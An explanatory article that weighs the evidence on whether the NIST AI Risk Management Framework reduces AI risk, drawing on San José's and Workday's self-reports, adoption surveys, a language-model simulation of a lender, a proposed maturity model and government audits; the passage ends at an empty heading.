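# Does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework work? Case studies and evidence of its effectiveness

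## What is the framework, and what did NIST promise to find out about it?

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that build, buy or use AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards, published it on 26 January 2023. The framework is a little over forty pages long. Its main part is a list of 72 outcomes that an organisation might aim for, such as keeping an inventory of its AI systems or having a way to switch one off. NIST wrote the list for any sector, size of organisation and kind of AI, and is now revising the framework.

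A companion document, the Roadmap, lists ten priorities for advancing the framework. Two of them are to measure whether the framework is effective and to produce case studies of its use, though both are weaker commitments than they sound.

### Origin and legal status

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2021), gave NIST's director two years to work with other public and private bodies on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and required periodic updates.

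Congress also specified what should be in it. The framework had to offer standards and methods for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and mitigating its risks. It had to supply common definitions of terms such as fairness and explainability, align with international standards where appropriate, draw on industry practice, and avoid prescribing particular products. And it had to "provide case studies of framework implementation". Case studies were therefore part of the original order, and not an extra that NIST thought of later. For all the AI work in that part of the law, Congress authorised $64 million for 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025. (An authorisation permits spending; the money itself needs a separate vote.)

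NIST drafted the framework in public, with a formal request for information, three workshops, and rounds of comment on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is voluntary, and organisations may adopt all 72 outcomes or only a few, in almost any order. NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". The framework also does not set a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation should be ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. If no law or sector rule sets a limit, the organisation defines a reasonable one.

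NIST does not certify anyone against the framework either. According to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, the "NIST AI RMF certifications" on the market are private training certificates, and NIST offers no attestation. So when a company says it follows the framework, there is no official check on that claim. Two companies could both truthfully say they follow it and have very few practices in common.

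The framework is voluntary, but the law can give organisations a reason to adopt it. According to *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, Colorado's AI Act, before it was overhauled, was the first US law to require organisations deploying AI to run a risk management programme aligned with a recognised framework, and NIST's was one of those it named. The analysis also says that courts already use such frameworks to define reasonable care in negligence cases, even in states with no AI statute. Modulos points to a Texas law under which alignment supports a defence. These incentives also affect the evidence, because an organisation that adopts the framework for legal protection has a reason to produce documents whether or not it changes anything else.

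### The four functions, followed through one purchase

The framework's four core functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides each function into categories, and each category into subcategories. The subcategories are the framework's 72 outcomes: 19 under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage.

Suppose a city receives more applications for emergency rent support than its caseworkers can read in a week. It plans to buy a tool that ranks the applications by urgency, so that staff can start at the top.

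Govern covers the whole organisation's policies, lines of responsibility and culture. GOVERN 6.1 calls for policies and procedures on AI risks from third parties, such as the vendor here. Before looking at any product, the city might write a purchasing rule that requires vendors to say what data they trained the tool on, let the city test it, and give notice before changing the model. The rule would also apply to the city's next AI purchase.

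Map establishes the context of a particular system. Under MAP 3.2, the city examines and documents the potential costs of errors, including non-monetary costs, in light of its own risk tolerance. A caseworker loses twenty minutes if the tool places a weak application near the top, but a family may lose its home before anyone opens the file if the tool places an urgent one near the bottom. By the end of this stage, NIST expects the city to know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead with the tool.

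The Measure function covers testing, before launch and in operation. Under MEASURE 2.11, the organisation should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The city could use the tool to rank last year's applications, which caseworkers have already judged. The city could then check whether urgent cases from disabled applicants, or from people who applied in Spanish, rank low more often than other urgent cases.

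In the Manage function, the city acts on what it has learned. MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms and clear responsibility to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. In practice, a named official would have the authority to turn off the ranking, and staff would know how to return to reading applications in order of arrival.

Suppose the city runs the bias test, finds that the tool does put disabled applicants at a disadvantage, and files a report. It has then met the literal terms of MEASURE 2.11, which covers evaluating and documenting. Other subcategories cover acting on the finding, and the city may not have selected them. By a simple count, 37 of the 72 subcategories call for something to be documented, including 15 of the 18 in Map. A few call for more, such as MEASURE 2.6, which calls for a demonstration that the system is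 safe and that its remaining risk is within the risk tolerance, though the organisation has often set that tolerance itself. Outside the list of subcategories, NIST also says that if a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage that risk.

The documents still have some value, because an auditor, a journalist or a new head of department can later use a written finding of bias. But a complete set of documents is weak evidence about what happened to the applicants.

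### What NIST promised

Section 4 of the framework covers its effectiveness in less than a page. NIST wrote there that evaluations of effectiveness "will be part of future NIST activities" and would include ways to measure "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems". It said it intends to work with others to develop metrics, methodologies and goals for these evaluations, and to share the results broadly. It also encouraged users to check periodically whether the framework has improved their ability to manage AI risks.

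The phrase about bottom-line improvements sets the highest standard in the section. NIST calls a system trustworthy if it is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control. Improving trustworthiness therefore means improving the system itself. In the example, the ranking tool would have to get better, and more paperwork in the purchasing department would not count.

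In the fifth item of the Roadmap, "Measuring the effectiveness of the AI RMF", NIST commits to working with experts in program evaluation (the study of whether public programmes achieve their aims), users of the framework and other interested parties. Together they are to establish methods to "capture, evaluate, and share insights about the Framework's use", and the results are to inform revisions. This is a weaker commitment than the one in section 4. Insights about use could mean a controlled comparison of organisations with and without the framework, or just a collection of users' impressions.

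Item 6 is to develop case studies of how a single organisation, sector or type of actor has used the framework. NIST distinguishes these from profiles, which either adapt the framework to a particular setting, such as hiring, or describe an organisation's current and desired practices. Case studies can more directly describe the challenges an organisation met and how it dealt with them, along with "resources, timeframes, and AI RMF effectiveness". This is a good specification, because a city considering the framework would want to know how many staff the work took, for how many months, what went wrong and whether it was worth it. NIST has since published some accounts from users, which can fairly be judged against item 6.

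The Roadmap begins by describing all ten items as activities that "could be carried out by NIST" with other organisations, or by those organisations independently. NIST's involvement "will depend in part on resources available". A fact sheet that NIST (2025) issued more than two years later again describes the Roadmap as work that others could do without NIST. Neither item has a deadline, and item 6 does not commit NIST to writing any case studies. These terms would make it hard to show that NIST had broken a promise.

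Congress listed case studies among the things the framework "shall" provide, and did not make them conditional on resources. AI RMF 1.0 has no section of case studies, and the Roadmap turned the requirement into a priority for later. NIST had a good reason to publish case studies after the framework, since nobody can write one until someone has used it, but that does not explain why NIST's part in them became optional.

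On a page before the table of contents, NIST calls the framework a "living document" and says it will regularly review the text's "content and usefulness" to decide whether it needs an update. NIST attaches a date to only one of its commitments, saying that "a review with formal input from the AI community is expected" no later than 2028. That review could include measurement, program evaluation or case studies, but the passage does not mention them, and a round of written comments would also satisfy the wording.

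### The nine expected benefits

Section 4 also contains a list of nine benefits that NIST expects users to gain. Sorted by kind, they look like this:

| Kind of benefit | What NIST expects |
|---|---|
| Processes and policies | Better processes for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, with clear documentation of outcomes |
| | Explicit processes for deciding whether to commission or deploy a system |
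| | Established policies and procedures for improving accountability |
| Awareness | Better awareness of how trustworthiness characteristics, risks and socio-technical approaches relate and trade off |
| | More knowledge of context, and so more awareness of downstream risks |
| Culture | A culture that gives priority to identifying and managing AI risks and impacts |
| Relations with others | Better information sharing within and between organisations |
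| | Stronger engagement with interested parties |
| Capacity | More capacity to test, evaluate, verify and validate AI systems |

None of the benefits NIST lists is a reduction in harm, such as fewer wrongful refusals, fewer injuries or smaller losses. The closest is the one on deployment decisions, since deciding not to deploy a bad tool prevents harm. But the benefit NIST names is having an explicit process, and a city can follow an explicit process and still make a bad decision.

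The list also doesn't quite match the sentence about "bottom-line improvements" in the same section, because that sentence is about AI systems and all nine benefits are about the organisations around them.

NIST had reasons to write it this way. Harms differ so much between a rent-support queue and a hospital scanner that a single list could hardly name them for both. NIST also acknowledges a lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness, and warns that people can oversimplify or game the measures that do exist. Better processes also show up sooner than a drop in rare accidents. NIST reasons that better processes can lead to more trustworthy systems, and that more trustworthy systems can do less harm. That is plausible, but NIST claims only that each step can happen, and evidence that an organisation has gained all nine benefits would not show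 whether its systems do less harm.

### Adoption, governance change and risk reduction

"Does the framework work?" therefore covers three questions. The first is about adoption, which is whether organisations use the framework at any depth, from a single comparison against the list to a standing programme. The second is about governance change, which is whether using it changes how organisations see, decide on or correct AI risks. Producing new documents is not enough. The third is about risk reduction, which is whether those changes make harm from AI less likely or less severe. This follows NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the seriousness of its consequences.

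Claims about the framework are often about adoption but sound like claims about whether it makes AI systems safer. For example, NIST has said in testimony that the framework is "exceptionally well-received" and that public and private bodies are adopting it or building it into their practices. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that any AI system has become safer.

The city could easily adopt the framework without changing its governance. It might pay a consultant for a spreadsheet comparing its existing rules with the 72 subcategories, then buy the tool it had already chosen. NIST wrote that effective risk management needs accountability, culture, incentives and commitment from senior people, and that "use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes". Even a real change may not be due to the framework. If the city's lawyers would have insisted on a bias test anyway, the framework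 did not cause it. Measuring the framework's effect requires knowing what the same city would have done without it, and a description of what the city did cannot show that.

Better governance may also fail to reduce risk, in ways that are harder for the organization to notice. Suppose the city tests the tool properly, finds the bias, delays the launch and makes the vendor fix it. The city has governed better, but it ran the test on last year's applicants, and this winter's may differ. NIST cautions that measurements in controlled conditions may not match the risks that emerge in use. The vendor may also update the model after the test. Caseworkers may rely more on the ranking because they know it has been tested, and stop looking at the applicants ranked lowest. Harm could also fall for reasons unrelated to governance. If the city hires ten more caseworkers in the same month, the backlog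 disappears and the order of the queue hardly matters.

To show that the framework reduced risk, someone would have to count the families who lost their homes while a valid application sat unread, and compare that number with how many would have lost them if the city had bought the tool without using the framework. Comparing it with the number under the old queue, which took applications in order of arrival, would show whether the city should have bought the tool at all. Without such figures, we don't know whether the framework reduced risk, and their absence doesn't show that it failed. NIST likewise says of AI systems that an inability to measure their risks does not imply that the risks are either high or low.

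## What do organisations that have used the framework report?

NIST publishes most of the accounts that organisations have written about using the framework. Its *Use Cases* web page groups them under government, industry and academia, and includes one by the City of San José in California and one by Workday, a business software company. NIST invites others to submit their own. Each organisation describes its own work, and NIST says it does not validate or endorse any organisation or its way of using the framework.

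The collection took a while to start. In July 2023 the Block Center, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, held a workshop with NIST on potential use cases in fields such as healthcare, financial services and local government. Two months later FedTech's *NIST’s Newest Research Center Helping Agencies Understand AI Risks* (2023) still described use cases as "on the horizon".

NIST also keeps a page of 22 statements about the framework, which it introduces by saying that the framework's success depends on widespread use. Most are congratulations from the launch, when nobody had results to report. Google wrote that its governance programme was aligned with the framework's approach. Microsoft praised the emphasis on impact assessments and testing, but said it was already doing both under its own standard. If so, the framework is unlikely to be the reason Microsoft does them. Only one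 statement, Workday's, links to a description of the framework in use. NIST last updated the page in September 2023.

### San José's self-assessment

The City of San José has just under a million residents. Before it assessed itself against the framework, it already reviewed every technology purchase, carried out impact assessments on medium- and high-risk proposals, monitored high-risk systems and kept a public register of the algorithms that affect residents. Staff then compared these practices with the framework's 72 subcategories and graded the city on each. A 1 meant that the city had taken no action, a 2 that work was at an early stage, a 3 that the practice was fully established, and a 4 that it was established and constantly improving.

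The averages were 2.3 for Govern, 2.3 for Manage, 2.8 for Map and 1.7 for Measure. The overall average, weighted by the number of subcategories in each function, was about 2.2, a little better than "early progress". These numbers are rough. The city gave no grades for individual subcategories, so a 2.3 could come from 2s and 3s or from a mixture of 1s and 4s. The city also graded itself, with no outside check, on whether practices existed, so a review process could earn a 3 without ever having stopped a bad purchase.

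The city attributed its low Measure score partly to buying most of its AI, because many Measure subcategories concern the technical development of models. Other cities also buy most of their AI. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), based on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities, found that purchasing practices shaped by decades-old laws and norms determine which AI a city acquires and who has the power to make decisions about it.

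Still, this explanation only goes so far, because a buyer can test what it has bought. San José's own list of gaps makes the point. The city found that it needed:

- a formal citywide AI policy, with roles, principles and an executive sponsor
- education for staff, both on AI in general and on the city's rules
- a formal way for the people who use a system to report problems with it
- procedures for evaluating systems, including stress tests, checks for drift (a change in performance over time), records of errors and a way to retire a system

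Everything in the last item applies at least as much to purchased systems as to those built in-house. It is also the area where the city committed to least. The city said it would draft a policy and provide regular education, but on evaluation it said only that it would "explore partnership with a third party". Fellows at the Paragon Fellowship later drafted a risk assessment framework for the city to use during and after procurement, drawing on NIST's guidance for generative AI among other sources, but a draft does not amount to routine testing.

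San José's criticisms may be the most useful part of its account. The city called the framework "a great tool", but told NIST that the exercise had been tedious and time-consuming, that practitioners might find the list overwhelming, and that a shorter one would serve them better. Staff ended up giving some items virtually the same rating and comment. They also criticised MAP 2.3 and MAP 5.1 as long lists of abstract or technical demands that many readers would struggle to understand and only a very mature programme could meet.

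San José acknowledged that NIST lets organisations concentrate on the subcategories that matter most to them, but the city chose to grade all 72 for completeness. A newcomer still has to read and understand the whole list before deciding what to leave out, so being selective doesn't save it much of the work.

It is odd that the city gave MEASURE 1.1 and MEASURE 2.2 as an example of two items too similar to be worth separating, because in AI RMF 1.0 the first is about choosing how to measure the most significant risks and the second is about evaluations that involve human subjects. Staff may have had a different item in mind, or they may have been reading less closely after several dozen items. Either possibility is a reason not to rely on the decimal places in the reported figures.

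### What San José did next

The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024), dated 28 June 2024, covers most of the first gap by setting out eight principles, making named officials responsible and requiring a risk review for AI systems. It bans some uses, including emotion analysis and fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety without meaningful human oversight. Staff who learn that an AI system has caused harm must report it within 24 hours. The city must halt any system that stops producing a positive outcome, unless the chief information officer grants an exception or approves a gradual phase-out. That rule is close to MANAGE 2.4 and addresses the missing procedure for retiring systems.

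Within days, the City of San José also had an *AI Incident Response Plan* (2024), in which it credits the framework and NIST's older guide to handling computer security incidents. The plan's five phases, from preparation to review afterwards, come from the security guide. The framework's contribution is harder to identify, though the triggers for a response are specific to AI and include falling accuracy, suspected algorithmic bias and a failure of human oversight. For the most serious incidents, the city manager's office and elected officials join the response. The plan also calls for a rehearsal at least once a year.

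These rules go beyond a gap analysis by giving particular people the authority to stop a system and specifying whom everyone else should call. They change governance at least on paper, but neither document gives an example of someone using that authority, which would show a change in practice. Neither document includes new grades either. If the city repeated the self-assessment on the same scale, readers could see whether the 1.7 had changed, though a better grade from the same graders would be modest evidence of improvement.

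San José would probably have done much of this without the framework. The city described the framework as a "supplementary tool" with which to "sanity check" its existing processes, and stated that all four missing components were part of its strategic plan for 2023–2024. It did not say whether they were in the plan before the comparison or were added because of it. If they were there first, the framework mostly confirmed what the city already knew. The framework's most likely contribution is the detail on evaluation, since a general strategic plan might miss drift, robustness and stress testing, but this is a guess. The city could settle the question by publishing the dates when the components were added to the plan.

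San José's most far-reaching step, founding the GovAI Coalition in November 2023, seems to have come from trouble with vendors rather than from its self-assessment. *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (Frueh, 2025) reports that the city and other agencies struggled to get some vendors to disclose what data they had used for training or how accurate their systems were. Leila Doty, a privacy and AI analyst for the city, traced the coalition to this difficulty, though the self-assessment may have made the problem more visible. Members share templates for policies and vendor contracts and press vendors as a group for more accountability. By September 2025 the coalition had over 850 member agencies.

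### Workday's account

Workday sells finance and human resources software to more than 10,000 organisations, and both builds and buys AI. Workday's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework* first describes an exercise much like San José's. The privacy and data engineering team matched the framework's categories and subcategories to Workday's master list of internal rules and checks (its "common control framework") and noted which areas needed work. A group from several departments then wrote new guidelines for responsible AI and changed how the company rates a product's risk. The teams involved also recorded who was responsible for what.

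Workday lists several results. It set up an advisory board, which includes its chief legal, technology and compliance officers, to approve new parts of the AI programme and handle difficult cases. It wrote a questionnaire for assessing other suppliers' AI tools. It also clarified separate reporting lines for people who develop AI and people who oversee it. The last change may be the most important, because a reviewer who reports to the head of a product has an obvious reason to approve it.

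All of these would count as governance changes if they work as described. But Workday does not report what they led to, such as how many products the board has delayed, how many suppliers failed the questionnaire, or whether any tool became fairer or more accurate. The section on results and impact contains no figures.

Workday also had reasons to praise the framework. By its own account it took part in every stage of the framework's development, and one of its presidents endorsed the framework at the launch. It uses the framework partly to show customers how rigorous its governance is. Its account may still be accurate, but a company in that position was unlikely to tell NIST that using the framework had not been worthwhile. San José's complaints are easier to believe because the city had little to gain from making them.

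According to Workday's *Responsible AI Practices*, the security firm Coalfire has since evaluated the company's AI processes against the framework, and the auditor Schellman has certified its programme to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Workday calls the evaluations independent, which is better than self-assessment alone, but it does not publish there what Coalfire examined or found. The page also includes protocols for testing fairness, which can use synthetic data or aggregated samples of output for products in development.

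In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate against older people, among others. In May 2025 the court conditionally certified the case as a collective action, which lets others with the same complaint join. These are allegations and don't test the framework, but they illustrate the outcome evidence that is missing, such as whether older applicants pass the screening as often as equally qualified younger ones.

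### Richmond is a teaching case

*AI Risk Management* (Giles, 2025), a teaching case from Virginia Tech, uses the city government of Richmond, Virginia, to show students how the framework can reveal gaps in oversight, bias testing and the involvement of affected people, especially when an outside company develops the AI. It is not evidence that Richmond's officials used the framework.

The city's documents don't suggest that they did. The City of Richmond's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) took effect in the same month as the case study and does not mention NIST's AI framework. But it has much in common with San José's policy. It lists ethical principles, puts one department in charge of reviewing and monitoring AI, requires staff training, and directs the city to get documentation from suppliers on their algorithms, training data and known biases.

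Richmond's example is some evidence of what San José would have done without the framework, but it is not conclusive. Richmond seems to have arrived at similar rules without a formal comparison against the framework's 72 subcategories. But the framework's ideas were circulating widely by 2025, and officials could have picked them up from other cities' policies without reading the framework itself. Like Richmond's policy, San José's does not mention the framework, though San José certainly used it, so searching city policies for "NIST" would be a poor way to count adopters.

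### How many organisations use it?

Organisations don't have to tell NIST when they adopt the framework, so estimates have to come from surveys, and the recent ones mostly cover something broader. BriefGlance's *Middle Market AI Adoption Outpaces Cybersecurity Governance, RSM Report Finds* summarises a 2026 report by the consulting firm RSM, in which 35% of middle-market companies used formal AI governance frameworks. More of them relied on staff training (51%) or data governance policies (46%). The question was about formal frameworks in general, so users of the NIST framework could make up most of that 35% or very little of it. A company that used the framework once as a sanity check, as San José did, might not count itself as a user.

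Netrio's *AI*, a post by an IT services company, reports a survey by the polling firm Censuswide of 401 US IT leaders at organisations with 200 to 5,000 employees. Of these organisations, 82% used AI somewhere, but only 42% of respondents said they had a formal AI policy with controls that they actively enforced. The question is better worded than most because it covers enforcement as well as written policy, but the results don't show which framework, if any, the policies were based on.

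Both surveys also rely on managers to describe their own organisations. In the RSM report, 96% of executives were confident in their cybersecurity, in a year when 24% had suffered a ransomware attack. The two figures are compatible, but executives this confident in their security may also overrate their AI governance.

Some aggregator sites claim that 40 to 60% of Fortune 500 companies use NIST's framework, but no primary survey has been found to support this. A survey would normally report its sample, its question and a single percentage, and a range of twenty percentage points looks more like an estimate. The figure therefore isn't reliable evidence of adoption.

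Academic work on the subject is thin. Simons and Broniatowski's simulation study, *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), starts from a gap between knowing about the framework and adopting it. It introduces the gap without giving its size or the number of firms behind it, and cites a 2025 article by F. H. Kolo on what helps and hinders "RMF adoption in mid-sized enterprises". It is unclear from that title whether Kolo's firms were adopting the AI framework, because "RMF" is also the usual abbreviation for NIST's older Risk Management Framework for information security. A gap between awareness and adoption is plausible, because many organisations endorsed the framework at its launch and few have described using it, but for now it is better treated as a reasonable hypothesis than as a measured result.

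### Volunteers' accounts as case studies

One honest volunteered account is enough to show that a way of using the framework is possible. A large city worked through all 72 subcategories, and a software company fitted them to controls it already had. One account can also reveal problems that NIST would not have found by rereading its own text, such as items that practitioners cannot tell apart.

These accounts are much worse at showing what usually happens. An organisation that gave up halfway, or finished and changed nothing, has little reason to write to NIST about it, and a company facing litigation has good reason to keep quiet. Gathering more accounts in the same way would therefore leave the same gap.

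In item 6 of the Roadmap, NIST asked for case studies that could cover challenges, resources, timeframes and effectiveness. San José's account covers challenges well. Neither San José's account nor Workday's gives the number of people who did the work, how long it took or what it cost, although San José's staff clearly thought it took too long. On effectiveness, both accounts describe only the new rules and structures. NIST could get some of the missing information without a research programme by asking each contributor at the start for the staff hours and, a year later, for one decision about an AI system that the framework changed.

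## Is there evidence that using the framework reduces risk?

The closest thing to a test so far is a simulation study by Simons and Broniatowski, systems engineering researchers at George Washington University. They had a language model play all the people applying the framework to a lending problem. These simulated people mostly did not come up with a response that would plausibly make harm less likely, though real people might do differently.

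### A simulated lender

The imaginary company is a consumer lender with two AI systems. A conventional model scores the risk of each loan, and an assistant built on a large language model helps underwriters (the staff who decide on loans). Each system has three problems: a questionable loan refusal with a weak justification, lending patterns that seem to disadvantage a legally protected group, and staff who have drifted from the intended workflow and rely too much on the tool.

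GPT-5.5 responded to each problem as a senior executive, a line executive, a middle manager and a "system owner", the person closest to the tool's daily use. Each prompt included the framework and asked what to do, who had the authority to do it and how it would affect the risk. The model gave five responses for each of the 24 combinations of two systems, three problems and four roles, for a total of 120.

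A language model then scored the responses, under instructions not to reward polish, length or fluent use of the framework's vocabulary. The main score covers four links in a chain, each worth 0, 1 or 2:

- whether the response turns the framework into work that someone in that role can do
- whether it identifies who owns the problem, who knows about it, who decides and who acts
- whether the work is useful to people at another level of the organisation
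- whether it reaches someone who can change something, and the decision comes back to the staff who must carry it out

The overall score is the lowest of the four scores, and only a 2 counts as strong. A response with 2, 2, 1 and 2 gets a 1. The rule is strict but sensible, because an excellent report on bias doesn't help applicants if it never reaches anyone who can change the system.

The scorer also judged two broader questions: whether the response created governance value, for example by improving how the company notices problems, makes decisions or corrects mistakes, and whether that governance would plausibly reduce risk. The second required a concrete mechanism for making harm less likely or less severe. The counts below exclude responses that only partly met the standard.

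| AI system | Responses | Governance value | Plausible risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring model | 60 | 27 | 17 |
| Language-model assistant | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Both | 120 | 57 | 22 |

All 120 responses got full marks for the first two links, so no failure in this simulation happened because the framework was too hard to understand. This is weak evidence about real staff, because San José's employees found a long list tedious, which is not a problem for a language model.

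Results differed sharply by role. All 30 responses from senior executives produced governance value, compared with 18 of 30 from line executives, 6 of 30 from middle managers and 3 of 30 from system owners. Simons and Broniatowski warn against concluding that executives reasoned better. A senior executive can pause a tool, while a system owner has to persuade someone else to do it. The score depends on reaching someone with authority, and senior executives nearly meet that condition by holding the job. The pattern still points to a practical difficulty, because the employees who are likely to notice a problem first often have the least power to stop it.

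The two AI systems produced governance value about equally often but differed on risk reduction. A company can monitor and adjust a risk-scoring model's thresholds and error rates. An assistant may influence which facts an underwriter notices and how they justify a decision, so it is harder to tell what to correct. When the problem was overreliance on the assistant, 7 of 20 responses produced governance value and none plausibly reduced risk. This may be the study's most useful result for organisations now giving such assistants to their staff.

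### How much the simulation can support

Every simulated employee had the framework, and no comparison group faced the same problems without it, so the 22 successes and 98 failures don't show how much the framework contributed. Without the framework, GPT-5.5 might have done much worse, or it might have done just as well using what it already knew about fair lending.

One of the clearest results, that none of the 63 responses without governance value reduced risk, follows partly from the definitions. The scorer's second question was whether *value-adding governance* would reduce risk, so a response without such governance could hardly qualify. Of the 57 responses with governance value, 35 still fell short on risk reduction. This figure is more informative because the definitions allowed all 57 to succeed.

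No real organisation took part either, and "plausible risk reduction" means that a language model found a convincing mechanism for reducing risk in a response also written by a language model. Simons and Broniatowski consider the test conservative because their simulated employees knew unusually well who had authority over what. That is reasonable, but a real middle manager can also spend months winning over a reluctant director, or say nothing for fear of losing a bonus, and a single written response captures neither.

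Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge that they simulated roles instead of observing teams, covered only one industry and two simplified systems, and used a scoring method that has not been validated. They did not aim to predict how real employees would behave. Their funding came through an institute for trustworthy AI supported by NIST and the National Science Foundation, but the results are unflattering to NIST, so there is little reason to suspect bias in the framework's favour.

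### A scale for grading adopters

Testing whether organisations that use the framework more thoroughly do less harm requires a way to grade how thoroughly they use it. NIST had published such scales for cybersecurity and privacy, but AI RMF 1.0 has none. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) proposed one, called a maturity model, in *Evolving AI Risk Management*. They argued that without a maturity model, organisations struggle to decide what to improve first, and investors and consumers struggle to judge them.

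The questionnaire has 60 statements in nine topics, which cover all the framework's subcategories. One statement is "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems." Evaluators can score every statement or only the topics, and they skip anything that does not yet apply, such as monitoring when a system is still being designed.

Each score runs from 1 to 5 and depends on three qualities: how much of the relevant material the organisation covers, how robust the activity is (whether it is regular, properly staffed and so on), and how wide a range of people contribute to it. Each quality is rated low (one point), medium (two) or high (three), and the points are added up. A total of three gives a score of 1, four or five gives 2, six or seven gives 3, eight gives 4, and nine gives 5.

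Suppose the city with the rent-support tool has trained staff test it thoroughly and regularly for bias, but never consults tenants or disability groups. The city would get seven points and a score of 3, which seems respectable. Under a weakest-link rule like the one in the lending simulation, it would get the lowest mark. Either rule is defensible, but the choice matters a lot when comparing cities by their scores.

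Evaluators using the model must also give evidence for each score. But the scores measure an organisation's processes, not how fair a system is in practice. Dotan and colleagues chose this because fairness depends heavily on context and they wanted organisations to define it for themselves. They accept that an organisation could therefore score well and still cause harm. They worry more broadly that risk management can become a "misleading veneer of trustworthy processes" that lends legitimacy to harmful practices. Adoption could even increase risk if buyers ask fewer questions after seeing a good score.

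They reply that companies can also game direct measures of harm. That is true, but counting wrongful refusals at least measures what matters to applicants.

Dotan and colleagues also cite earlier research on large companies in 2022. Of these companies, 76% reported making commitments on AI ethics, employing people to work on it or speaking publicly about it. Only 9% reported practices such as documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Some may have done more than they disclosed. These figures predate the framework's publication, so they cannot show whether it has narrowed the gap between commitment and practice.

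Before publishing the model, its designers tried it out with a convenience sample of start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, including members of the NIST team behind the framework. They expected large differences between evaluators and left case studies to later work. At that stage, they had not shown that two evaluators would give the same company similar scores, let alone that companies with higher scores did less harm.

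### What auditors have found

Outside auditors can check whether an organisation follows its own procedures. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that inspectors at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) found 82 uses of AI, 73 of which lacked an authorisation to operate, the formal approval a federal system needs before use. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), by the department's Office of Inspector General, records that the office made four recommendations and accepted the department's response to all of them.

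A self-assessment like San José's, which graded whether practices existed, could easily have missed this. But the inspectors judged the department against requirements from the White House budget office, so their finding does not show whether NIST's framework works.

The inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs found that the department gave clinical staff generative AI chat tools without proper oversight, according to FedScoop. This created "risks for patient safety" and limited the department's ability to monitor errors. If a hospital cannot monitor errors well, a lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence that no patients were harmed.

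*DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (Nextgov, 2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general praised several steps, including the appointment of a chief AI officer, but listed 20 areas for improvement. Like the accounts that volunteers send to NIST, this suggests that it is easier to create new posts and committees than to establish reliable practice.

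In April 2025 New York's state comptroller criticised the state's AI policy for inadequate guidance and "non-existent training", News From The States reports. The state's technology office had already updated the policy that March in response to the findings. The comptroller made seven recommendations, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025). Of the agencies examined, only the Department of Motor Vehicles had a policy requiring review, and it had no specific procedures to enforce it. The audit is more clearly linked to the updated policy than the framework is to anything San José or Workday did.

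Audits do not always lead to quick change, though. The same comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in New York City's agencies in 2023. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that three years later the city had only partially implemented his recommendations. The city made slow progress even though an auditor gave it specific recommendations and returned to check, so organizations probably make even slower progress when they follow a voluntary list with no auditor.

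An audit of one department has no comparison group, and auditors look for faults, unlike volunteers, who tend to report successes. A forthcoming federal audit may provide more evidence about the framework itself. Its announcement, *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, from the inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services, lists the framework among "federal requirements", even though the framework is voluntary.

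### No fixed limit on risk

An auditor would find it difficult to test an organisation against the framework because NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. If one lender accepts one wrongful refusal in 1,000 applications and another accepts one in 20, each could document that its system stays within its tolerance, even though the second allows wrongful refusals at fifty times the rate.

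Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, criticise the framework for being voluntary and for not setting a risk tolerance. They propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that certain risks stay below limits the regulators set. Their model is the nuclear industry, where companies must show that a reactor's design is expected to result in core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They give an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for the risk that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major threat to global security.

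Wasil and colleagues credit NIST with introducing a common language for AI risk, and they strongly agree with its statement that development should stop when risks are unacceptable. But they disagree with NIST about who should decide which risks are acceptable, and would give that decision to a regulator rather than to the organisation that wants to launch the system.

The usual reply is that tolerances depend on context, since the framework covers everything from email sorting to medical scans. Dhiman (2026) adds in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that NIST focused on outcomes rather than prescribing methods so that the framework would still apply as technology changed. Dotan and colleagues saw its voluntary status as an advantage because it encourages organisations to keep improving instead of treating the work as a compliance checklist. Flexibility may also attract organisations that would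 resist a strict rule, but the available adoption figures are too poor to test this.

The point about context is a good argument against a single limit for all AI, but a weaker one against limits for particular uses. Nuclear regulators, for example, set a limit for reactors without setting one for every machine. Wasil and colleagues restrict their proposal to advanced, high-risk systems, so a voluntary framework could still cover everything else. Measurement is a more serious obstacle, because a limit of 1 in 100,000 is useful only if someone can estimate the risk that precisely. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary technical evidence needs more research. The rate of wrongful loan refusals is much easier to estimate, because a lender makes thousands of decisions that someone can check.

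### Legal defences as an incentive

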